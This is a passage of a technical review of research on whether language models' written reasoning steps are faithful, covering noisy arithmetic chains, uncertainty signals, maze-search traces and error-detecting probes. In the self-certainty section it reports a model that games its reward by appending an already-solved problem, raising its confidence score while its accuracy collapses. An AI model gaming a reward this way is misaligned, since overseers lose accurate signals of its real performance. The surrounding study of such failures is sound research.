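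They drew phase diagrams with training time on one axis and step noise, from 0.001 to 0.9, on the other. They labeled each point as stepwise, mixed or skip-step according to which of the three divergences was smallest. With little step noise, a run had two phases, format and stepwise. As the noise increased, runs had three phases and then all four. At the higher noise levels, longer training made the network rely more on the prompt.

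The diagrams have no category for a network that hedged between 21 and 96. Its output would be far from uniform, so it would probably count as stepwise or skip-step. The diagrams therefore can't show whether some networks between the named phases hedged in this way.

The boundaries in the diagrams are also irregular. Across three versions of the ε1 = 0.1 diagram with different random seeds, both the timing of the transitions and the final phase varied. The order of the phases therefore seems more reliable than any prediction of when a network will enter a phase or whether it will get past the mixed mode.

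### Depth, modulus and notation

The four phases do not depend on using 97 as the modulus. With modulus 83, a three-layer network's accuracy again reached 90%, stayed flat and then rose to about 99%, and its entropy followed a similar course to the original run's. Putting parentheses around the product in the prompt, as in (2×9)−19, also made almost no difference, though this is a mild test because the parentheses don't change the calculation.

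Depth mattered more. The five-layer network switched to following the prompt between 5,000 and 10,000 updates into training, and its entropy fell more or less steadily, with no temporary rise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger network went through the stepwise and mixed phases too quickly for the rise in average entropy to show. This is plausible, because they tested it once every 1,000 updates and only a handful of measurements fall in that period. The network could also have skipped the mixed mode, or passed through it when it already wrote nearly all its steps correctly, in which case average entropy might not rise. Measuring the divergence from uniform on inconsistent chains more often could distinguish between these explanations.

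When the researchers gave the five-layer network a harder task, with modulus 113, the rise in entropy returned and the phases were again distinct. They take this as evidence that the phases persist at larger scale, but it supports a more limited claim, that the mixed mode is easy to see when the task is hard for the network's size. The larger modulus also makes the data sparser because it allows about 2.9 million different prompts. If the training set stayed the same size, about half of these would never appear in it, compared with a third before. Having fewer examples per prompt could by itself slow the switch to skip-step reasoning.

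### Do other networks go through these phases in reverse?

Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on worked solutions may make reasoning less faithful. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) instead recommend training for longer. They found that transformers often gave right answers with wrong traces early in training, and that traces and answers became consistent later.

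Pengmei and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on questions about an invented database of 1,000 entities. In the comparison task, a prompt might ask which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is tallest. The trace lists their heights, 65, 72 and 68, and the answer is Bob. In the sorting task, the answer lists everyone in order of height. Training covered every individual fact, but included comparison and sorting questions about only 90% of the entities. The researchers tested the networks on questions about the other 10%, over as many as 200,000 training updates.

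They measure unfaithfulness as the accuracy of the final answers minus the share of outputs in which the answer and the whole trace are both right. This gap was near zero at first, grew to a peak and then closed. It peaked higher and closed later for questions that involved more entities. By this measure, the order is the reverse of that in the arithmetic run, where right answers after wrong steps became common only late in training.

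However, the measure doesn't show that the networks ignored their traces. Pengmei and colleagues did not edit the traces to see whether the answers changed. Also, in their comparison task, unlike in the arithmetic one, a wrong step often leads to the right answer. For example, if the network writes 60 instead of 68 for Chloe's height, Bob is still the tallest. With three people, replacing one height at random leaves who is tallest unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

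A perfectly stepwise network could therefore produce the same gap. Suppose it gets each of three heights right 80% of the time, makes random errors otherwise and always picks the largest number it has written. Its whole trace will be right 51% of the time, but its answer will be right about 82% of the time. This gap of roughly 30 points disappears as the network learns the heights. The gap would also tend to be larger on questions with more people, because there are more heights to get wrong and a single error is less likely to change who comes out tallest.

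For sorting, the scoring adds to the gap. Pengmei and colleagues gave partial credit for answers with some entities in the right position, while the stricter score required everything to be right. A network that gets every step of the trace right but swaps two entities in its answer therefore widens the gap.

Two of their other results make an early shortcut less likely. First, accuracy on the intermediate values rose faster than accuracy on the answers. They take this to mean that the networks used shortcuts despite having the knowledge they needed, but it also means that the networks learned to write the steps before they could reliably answer. Second, networks trained without traces learned much more slowly. When training included the largest share of three-entity comparisons, these networks took more than 60,000 updates to reach half of their final accuracy on such questions, compared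 with about 12,000 for networks trained with traces. On sorting three unfamiliar entities, they were right 18% of the time, compared with 92% for networks trained with traces. This is not conclusive, because training on traces might also help a network learn a direct route. A better test would be to change Bob's height from 72 to 50 early in training and see whether the answer changes to Chloe.

The final results of the two experiments are easier to reconcile. Pengmei and colleagues trained only on correct traces, and the arithmetic networks also learned to use their steps when trained on error-free chains. Longer training may therefore hurt mainly when the data contain damaged steps followed by correct answers.

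Responsiveness can also depend on whether the model writes out its steps. The loss of responsiveness that Jin and colleagues found appeared in a small GPT-2 model trained with COCONUT, which replaces written steps with hidden states one stage at a time. The model answered questions about which of two points a chain of links leads to. Over two stages, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But when an edited link made the other option correct, the model switched its answer on only 28.3% of the questions it had got right, down from 69.5%. Delaying the move to fully hidden reasoning also delayed this drop, which suggests that the training schedule is a cause. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the phases appeared without any change in the training data.

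Jin and colleagues then trained separate COCONUT models on two versions of the GSM8K word problems, one with a choice of two answers and one where the model had to produce the number itself. At different points in training, they replaced all the hidden steps with random noise. As training went on, the noise changed the answer less and less often in the two-choice version and more and more often in the open-ended version.

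## Is a near-uniform output a form of abstention?

The arithmetic networks can't write a refusal to answer, as a person could after getting two different results for 2×9−19. Their vocabulary contains only numbers, operators and arrows, and every training chain ends in a number. The closest they can come to abstaining is to spread their probability so widely that no answer stands out.

Whether a near-uniform output counts as abstention depends partly on how the distribution is used. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) separates abstaining from guessing in a formal model, where a language model that never learned the answer to a question outputs "I don't know" with some probability and otherwise picks evenly among the possible answers. Only the guesses add to its error rate. With 97 possible answers, a guess is wrong 96 times in 97. If software samples a token from a flat distribution,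 the user sees only a number, perhaps 53, with no sign that 52 was equally likely. A flat distribution therefore works as abstention only if someone reads the probabilities and has a rule for when to decline.

It is also unclear whether a flat distribution is a good response to a contradiction. The arithmetic task is simple enough that we can calculate whether it is.

### The best response to a contradiction

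The noise levels determine how often each route is right when the two disagree. Wang and colleagues do not give these figures. The ones below are calculated from their noise rules and ignore rare coincidences.

With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, 10.9% of training chains contain a contradiction. In those chains, the prompt is right about 91% of the time (9.9 of the 10.9 percentage points), the step is right about 8% of the time (0.9), and neither is right about 1% of the time (0.1). For 2×9−19 → 40−19 → again, the best prediction therefore assigns about 91% probability to 96, 8% to 21, and the remaining 1% to all other answers.

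When both noise levels are 0.1, the split is 47% for the prompt, 47% for the step and 5% for neither. The two routes are tied, but the split is still far from uniform, since a uniform distribution would give each candidate about 1%. Even at the highest noise levels Wang and colleagues tested, 0.5 for the prompt and 0.9 for the step, the prompt's answer would be right in 47% of contradictions. A uniform answer would be optimal only if every prompt and step contained a random number.

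The next table gives the average loss, in nats per answer, of four ways to respond. It assumes that the network is calibrated.

| ε1, ε2 | Step alone | Uniform if the routes disagree | Prompt alone | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 0.1, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

The first row fits the order of the phases. A stepwise network that learns to flatten its output after a contradiction cuts its loss from 0.78 to 0.50. It can then cut the loss to 0.10 by answering from the prompt, which would explain why the flat output can be temporary.

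The results don't show why the network goes through the flat stage instead of moving directly to the prompt. Perhaps detecting a mismatch is easier than computing the second answer. The network can detect the contradiction by comparing its own product, 18, with the written 40, but to answer 96 it must also subtract 19 from that product.

The same row raises a small doubt about the last phase. Wang and colleagues report that this network's divergence from the best possible predictor eventually approached zero. But a predictor that uses only the prompt differs from the best one by 0.06 nats on average, so a network with near-zero divergence could match either. The final network may still give the step's answer some of the 8% probability that the best predictor would.

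The third row is relevant to the run that ended in stepwise reasoning but may have passed through the mixed mode. For a well-calibrated stepwise network, switching to a flat response would have raised the loss fivefold. So if this network did pass through the mixed mode, it probably did so before it had properly learned to use the step.

### How flat is flat?

The middle row, where both noise levels are 0.1, is the hardest to explain. The network stayed in the mixed mode until training ended, even though an exactly uniform response to contradictions has a loss of 0.87 nats, higher than using either route alone. When ε2 is 0.1, the uniform response has a lower loss than a calibrated stepwise network only if ε1 is below about 0.08.

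The stepwise network may have been overconfident. If it gave the step's answer a probability of 99.9%, its loss would be about 1.15 nats, and flattening its output would be an improvement.

The other possibility is that the output was not quite uniform. If the network gives each of the two candidates 1.7% instead of 1%, its loss already drops to that of a single route. If it gives them 5% each, its loss falls to 0.59 nats, and its distribution is still only 0.08 nats from uniform. On a plot that covers several nats, 0.08 is hard to tell from zero.

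A divergence near zero rules out a two-peaked split between 21 and 96, but not a weak preference for them over the other 95 numbers. Averaging the probabilities of the two candidates directly would show whether that preference exists. If both were consistently above 1%, the network would be better described as hedging badly than as abstaining.

### Could it just be the base rate?

In this task, every number from 0 to 96 is equally common as an answer because c is equally likely to be any of them. A uniform output therefore matches the base rate, which a network would predict if it had no access to the prompt or the step. The uniform output might reflect uncertainty about two conflicting results, or it might be a default that appears whenever the computation fails.

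In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text. They found that the networks' predictions moved toward a constant default as the test inputs, such as noisy photographs, became less like the training data. This default was roughly the best prediction available without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

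Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs fit poorly with the patterns in the network's weights, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that the network adds at each layer whatever the input, and the biases alone produce an output close to the base rate. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a network relying on its biases in this way outputs a default derived from the data instead of computing the rule behind them.

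If contradictory chains are unfamiliar in this sense, a flat output needs no self-verification to explain it. There are two reasons to doubt that they are. First, contradictions were common in the noisy training data. At ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, about 218,000 of the training chains contained one. (Any particular combination was still likely to be new, since about 175 million contradictory pairs of prompt and step are possible.)

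Second, the networks trained without noise had no contradictions in their training data, yet they confidently followed a replaced step instead of producing a near-uniform output. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which any novel contradiction sends the network back to the base rate. It isn't conclusive, because 40−19 is an ordinary step for a network that ignores the prompt, and the combination of prompt and step can be unfamiliar only to a network that has begun to use both.

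A task with unevenly distributed answers could distinguish between the explanations. One could select the training chains so that half have answers from 0 to 9, giving each of those numbers a base rate of 5% and each of the others about 0.6%. One could also choose which chains to damage so that half of the answers after a contradiction are from 80 to 89. The test chains would have candidate answers outside both ranges, such as 21 and 50.

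| Response to a contradiction | Numbers with the most probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly uniform | none |
| Return to the general base rate | 0 to 9 |
| Base rate learned for contradictions | 80 to 89 |
| Weighing the two results | 21 and 50 |

A peak from 0 to 9 would support the objection, because the network would be treating a contradiction like any other input it could not handle. A peak from 80 to 89 would show that it detects contradictions and has learned which answers tend to follow them, even if it cannot yet weigh the two results. An exactly uniform output would be the best evidence for something like deliberate abstention, but it is also the least likely outcome, because it would have a higher loss than predicting the base rate for contradictions. Wang and colleagues did not vary the task in this way, so their results are compatible with the first three rows.

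### From a distribution to a decision

The study by Kang and colleagues also shows that a flat distribution doesn't by itself make a network abstain. They gave networks a choice between classifying an image and abstaining, with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One type of network learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for naming any particular one is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so this network abstained when it defaulted to the average rewards. An ordinary classifier defaulted to the label frequencies. It almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were, because abstaining had never been the correct label in training.

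Under the same rewards, a uniform output in the arithmetic task would discard information needed to decide whether to answer. At ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, the best predictor assigns 91% probability to the prompt's answer after a contradiction, so answering earns 0.54 on average and is better than abstaining. When both are 0.1, its top answer has only 47% probability and answering would lose 1.63 on average, so it should abstain. A network with a uniform output would abstain in both cases, which is correct only in the second.

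The simplest decision rule for a language model is a threshold on the entropy of its output distribution. If the entropy is above the threshold, the software declines to answer, tries again or passes the question to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues cite two methods that use related signals, one to train a model and one to choose among its answers. Both show that confidence carries some information about correctness, but neither measures exactly what would change if two results contradicted each other.

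#### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for being confident. Their measure, self-certainty, is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's distribution p, averaged over all the tokens it writes. This is D(U‖p), whereas Wang and colleagues use the opposite order, D(p‖U). The order matters a great deal when a model is torn between two answers, as a calculation for 97 possible answers shows:

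| Distribution | D(p‖U) | Self-certainty, D(U‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| 99% on one answer | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| 49.5% on each of two answers | 3.79 | 4.41 |

Self-certainty mostly reflects how little probability the unlikely tokens receive. It would drop for the flat response that Wang and colleagues describe, but a split between 96 and 21, which would be the better response to a contradiction, scores nearly the same as settling on 96.

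Self-certainty worked fairly well as a training signal. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K word problems rose from 67.3% to 79.2%. The same training method reached 82.6% when it rewarded correct answers, and 82.0% when it rewarded matching the most common of the model's own sampled answers.

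The reward also failed when a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This easy text raised its average self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. An average over tokens can evidently rise without the model becoming surer of the answer that matters. Letting the scorer change along with the model prevented it from learning to append solved problems.

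### Certain tokens, uncertain answers

Entropy over tokens differs from entropy over answers in two ways. The more obvious difference is that token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. If a model gives similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore", its token entropy rises, although both lead to the same number. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that averaging entropy over the whole text gives uncertainty about wording the same weight as uncertainty about the answer.

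Looking only at the answer token avoids this, but introduces the second difference. By the time the model reaches the answer, it has already written a particular trace. Suppose that a perfectly stepwise model writes 18−19 in 70% of its attempts and 17−19 in the other 30%, and then subtracts without error. Its answer token has an entropy of 0 in every attempt. Over many attempts, however, it answers 96 in 70% of cases and 95 in 30%, which is an entropy of 0.61 nats. In general,

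H(answer) = average of H(answer | trace) + I(answer; trace)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the trace reveals about the answer. The entropy at the answer token is part of the first term and misses the second. This has an uncomfortable consequence for faithful models. The more strictly the answer follows from the written steps, the more of the uncertainty lies in the choice of steps, and the less of it shows at the answer.

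*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that there is no consensus on what entropy within a reasoning trace captures. Some of the work it reviews treats high-entropy tokens as real forks in the reasoning, while other work finds this entropy uninformative.

Semantic entropy estimates the left side of the equation by sampling. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) draws several answers to the same question and uses a second, smaller model to judge whether the answers in each pair imply each other. It groups the answers that do and computes the entropy over the groups, so the result reflects differences in content but not in wording.

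*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples give D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. That exceeds the limit of 1.34 bits, so the system passes the question to a larger model, which correctly answers B.

A model that gives "D" a probability above 99.9% should almost never produce three other letters in five attempts. One explanation is that the samples came from different settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more frequent). The two measurements would then describe different distributions, and the gap between them would be partly an artifact. The other explanation is that the samples diverged in the text before the letter, in which case the example illustrates the missing term in the equation.

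### When sampled chains disagree

Sampling several chains is closer to the arithmetic contradiction than token entropy is, because it compares finished results. The usual method, called self-consistency or majority voting, takes the most common answer, and the size of the majority serves as a confidence score.

This agreement score often detects errors better than any signal from a single response. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. Agreement among five samples flagged errors better than the best single-response signal, with an AUROC 0.19 higher on trivia questions and 0.11 higher on GSM8K. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random right answer, so 0.5 is chance. In *How Language Models Fail* (2026), agreement also predicted failures far better than uncertainty within one response,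 scoring about 0.78 against 0.42 on a measure that rewards finding failures with few false alarms. Combining the two helped a little, but with only 198 questions the gain was within the margin of error.

#### Voting by confidence

The second method that Wang and colleagues cite combines voting with confidence. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 512 traces per problem, discarded those with low confidence and weighted the remaining votes. They measured confidence over stretches of about 2,000 tokens, because an average over the whole trace can hide one bad passage.

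| Model and competition | One trace | Majority vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The last column uses confidence at the end of each trace. Filtering made the result worse in the third row. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to traces that were confident but wrong. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so the drop is about one problem and the gain in the second row is about four. Keeping 90% of the traces was safer but usually changed little.

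The benefit also seems to depend on having very many traces. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that with 128 traces per problem, similar filters barely changed the majority vote, except when they discarded 90% of the traces. That leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiment.

#### Errors that every sample repeats

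Disagreement among samples cannot reveal an error that all of them share. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of a selected group of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement among samples detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. Final-layer entropy did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

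Selection explains much of the apparent reversal from the earlier results. If a model gives an answer at least 95% probability, its samples will nearly always agree, so agreement can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Entropy can still vary within that narrow range. Sampling is therefore useful for finding questions on which a model's answers vary, but detecting confident errors requires some other signal.

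One option is to compare the model's answers with those of other models, because repeated samples from one model share its weights and often its mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that on questions where a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. The contradiction in the arithmetic task is likewise informative because the prompt and the step go wrong independently.

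Agreement is also little evidence of whether each chain is faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared 1, 5 and 20 chains per problem on 100 GSM8K problems. Voting over five chains raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5's went from 78% to 74%, a change within the margin of error. Mehta measures faithfulness as the share of chains whose answer differs from the one the model gives without reasoning. Claude's score rose from 0.27 with one chain to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty. Drawing more chains does not change how the model produces each one, so the average score should have stayed about the same, and the jump more likely comes from the measurement than from voting.

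Training a model to give consistent outputs can also make those outputs near-uniform. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose consistency between a model's outputs as a general training goal, but warn that a model could meet it by giving answers too cautious to contradict each other. In the extreme case, a network could answer every chain with a uniform distribution, which would be perfectly consistent but right only about 1% of the time. They suggest combining the consistency goal with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers.

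## Do models trained on other synthetic tasks check their steps?

The arithmetic chains have only one written step between the prompt and the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on traces that can run to thousands of tokens, in which a program can check every entry. The transformers sometimes gave the right answer after a faulty trace. Those trained on traces from other problems did about as well as those trained on matching traces, and sometimes much better.

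### Mazes with checkable traces

Each problem is a maze on a 30×30 grid, and the answer is a plan, a path from a start cell to a goal cell. The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could visit next. For each cell, A* adds the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the number still needed to reach the goal. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest total from the list and adds that cell's free neighbors. The trace records each cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* removes it.

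Once the search has reached the goal, the trace alone is enough to reconstruct the path, by starting at the goal and repeatedly moving to a neighboring cell that is one move closer to the start. A network could therefore get the plan from the trace or work it out from the maze in the prompt, the same two options as in the arithmetic task.

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with a reduced vocabulary and random starting weights. They trained one network on 500,000 tree mazes, in which only one path connects any two cells without doubling back, and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. Their checker replays a trace and rejects it at the first illegal entry, such as a cell inside a wall. It also rejects a trace if the network's plan differs from the path that the trace leads to.

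The first network solved 79.9% of new tree mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans came with a valid trace. The second solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and 81.1% of its correct plans came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if validity reliably predicted correctness, the shares with valid traces would be 100%.

This standard is strict because one bad entry makes a whole trace invalid. A* explores many cells that are not on the final path, so a network that gets its plan entirely from the trace could make a mistake in a dead end and still produce a correct plan, just as Bob was still the tallest when the network got Chloe's height wrong. For traces this long, 97.7% is close agreement.

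The agreement weakened on harder mazes. Another network, trained on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct plans on new mazes in that range. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the share was 51.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. If errors came at a constant rate per token, the extra length alone would have lowered the share of valid traces only to about 78%.

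In about 8% of the tree-maze network's outputs across five kinds of maze, the checker also found a valid trace followed by a path that differed from the one in the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but it could also be a copying error. In a tree maze, a path that differs from the one in a valid trace is almost always wrong, so the network may have made a mistake while copying the path from its trace. Changing an entry in the trace and seeing whether the final path changes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

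### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each example kept its own maze and correct plan, but the trace between them came from a search of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of mazes each network solved. The depth-first mazes are tree mazes with long corridors, and the cave mazes have open chambers and loops.

| Training data | Tree mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave mazes | Random-wall mazes |
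|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes, plans only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tree mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tree mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they solved about as many tree mazes as the other networks and far more cave and random-wall mazes. The advantage on cave and random-wall mazes remained when the researchers repeated the random-wall training with different starting weights.

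This fits the arithmetic result, where networks stopped using the written step once step noise passed a threshold. Swapping every trace is the extreme case of such noise. A trace from another maze contains no information about the right path, so training on swapped traces should produce skip-step reasoning. The high accuracy shows that skip-step reasoning can work well on this task.

It is less obvious why irrelevant traces help at all, given that the network trained on plans alone solved only 10% of tree mazes. The trace may help by allowing more computation before the network writes its plan. Every position in the trace can draw on the maze in the prompt, so useful results could build up in the activations even if the written tokens are about another maze. Alternatively, predicting traces during training may teach the network how the grid works, such as which cells are neighbors. Training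 on filler of the same length, such as one repeated token, would help separate these explanations, because filler allows the extra computation without teaching the network about the grid.

#### Mixtures of right and wrong traces

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 tree mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when all traces were correct or all were swapped. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones.

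The need to check traces may also contribute to the dip. When half the traces are swapped, the best strategy is to check whether the trace belongs to the maze, follow it if it does, and otherwise work from the prompt. The check is easy, since a trace from another maze will usually have the wrong start cell. But the network has to learn both methods as well as the check, with fewer useful examples of each method. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether any network learned to do this. One test would be to give a network trained on half-swapped traces a trace from another maze and see whether it still solves the maze in its prompt.

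#### When the direct route runs out

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on iGSM, a synthetic set of school word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of each kind of organ in each manatee, and asks how many organs a salt marsh has. The arithmetic is modulo 23. A program records which quantities depend on which, so it can check every line of a solution.

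The researchers trained transformers with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations. A network trained on swapped traces still solved 82% of new problems in that range, but nearly all the problems it solved were short. It solved almost every problem with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. A network trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems. On problems with 20 or more operations, the network trained on swapped traces solved about 17%, barely above the roughly 15% scored by always answering 0.

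We would expect this if the swapped network had to work from the prompt, since it can only compute so much before it has to output a single number. A maze plan is easier to produce from the prompt because the network writes it one move at a time, so the answer itself contains intermediate results.

Even the network trained on correct traces wrote some invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers had an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. These answers may still have come from the traces, because the checker rejects a line that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value, and with only 23 possible answers, some wrong derivations will end on the right one. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness.

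### Does reinforcement learning repair the traces?

After training a model on worked examples, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and its successful attempts are made more likely. Valmeekam and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem, and rewarded correct plans regardless of the traces. The table shows each network's results on the kind of maze it was trained on.

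| Network | Mazes solved, before → after | Correct plans with a valid trace, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Tree mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

All four networks solved more mazes, but only one wrote better traces. For the random-wall network trained on correct traces, the share of all mazes with a correct plan but an invalid trace rose from about 11% to about 50%, which more than accounts for its gain in accuracy. Its most common error by then was processing a cell it had never added to the list. That breaks the rules of A*, but such a trace might still be useful if it only leaves out entries the network no longer needs.

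Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, found a similar separation on the GSM8K word problems. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on worked solutions with errors inserted. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. By this measure, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution had errors. Reinforcement learning then brought both groups of models to about 60%.

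The model did better when it started from incorrect examples than from correct ones. It reached 69.3% starting from eight three-line traces, each with a false sum of random numbers, compared with 60.9% from eight traces with correct sums and 35.0% from reinforcement learning without any examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly teach a model the form of a solution, and that it discovers how to reason during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but it explains where the skill comes from, not whether the final model depends on the steps it writes. It may well depend on them, because it practiced on undamaged problems and earned rewards for solving them.

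### How much do the mazes say about other models?

In a position paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the maze results and related work to argue that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They write that phrases such as "hmm" and "aha" may only imitate how people write when working through a problem. They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. On tree mazes, the tree-maze network wrote longer traces when A* needed more work (rank correlation 0.98), but on random-wall mazes it did not (0.02). On grids with no maze at all, where the search is trivial, it solved 5 of 100 and often wrote until it ran out of space.

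They worry about misplaced trust, citing one of their own studies in which people who saw a trace, or a summary of one, were more likely to accept a wrong answer. They recommend checking the solution itself rather than the trace. They allow that a trace can be interpretable, but say this may be an accident of the training data that users can't rely on.

The warning about style and trust is well supported. The larger claim, that a trace's meaning is not what makes it useful, is harder to extend beyond the small maze networks. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times larger, on 50,000 tree mazes with traces written in English:

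| Fine-tuning data | Tree mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original model, which solved 1.3% of tree mazes. But the model trained on plans alone also did far better than the original. Compared with training on plans alone, swapped traces gave no benefit on any of these mazes, while correct traces added 21 points on the depth-first ones. So the content of the trace did matter for this model, at least on some mazes. The results on long iGSM problems also suggest that trace content matters.

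Training on swapped traces also changes what a network learns, so we can't use it to learn how a network trained on correct traces uses those traces. The arithmetic networks could have ignored their intermediate steps too, but with clean data they learned to rely on them.

A transformer computes new activations at every token, and these can carry information that is not in the text. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue in their position paper that a model has no internal state that could change at an "aha" moment. They reason that the only difference afterward is one more token in the model's context. Researchers can test whether the activations contain information about a mistake.

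### A network that registers its mistakes

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied this on the iGSM problems two years before the swapping experiment. Each line of an iGSM solution begins by naming the quantity it will calculate. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before calculating the others it depends on. For example, a solution might name the number of organs in a salt marsh before it has calculated the number of organs in each manatee.

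The researchers trained a network only on error-free solutions, then trained a probe to tell, right after the network named a quantity, whether that quantity was ready to calculate. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities, and it detected the network's first mistake about 60% of the time.

That figure is better than it sounds. Guessing would not give 50% here, because the probe rarely says that a quantity is unready when it is in fact ready. These are also the cases in which the network itself had just chosen wrongly. Ye and colleagues suggest that before it names a quantity, the network has to consider many candidates at once, and that afterward it can concentrate on one and is better placed to notice what is missing. (A newer study, *ChainSearch* (2026), found that whether a model's final answer will be correct becomes easier to decode as its trace goes on, in a synthetic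 search task with backtracking.)

The network that Ye and colleagues probed could not delete lines it had written, so they added software that deleted a line whenever the probe flagged a mistake. The network then tried again, up to ten times per problem. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Replacing the probe with a perfect error detector improved accuracy much more.

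#### Training on corrections

The researchers had more success when they put mistakes into the training data. Before some of the correct lines in a solution, they inserted the name of a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker meaning "go back". They trained new networks from scratch on these solutions with the same total number of tokens as before, so the training data contained fewer problems.

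When each line of the training data had a 50% chance of an inserted mistake, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 78% to about 95%. The trained network mostly did not make mistakes itself. A network trained with a 20% chance reached 92% and went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Keeping the network from learning to produce the inserted mistakes did not require excluding them from the training loss.

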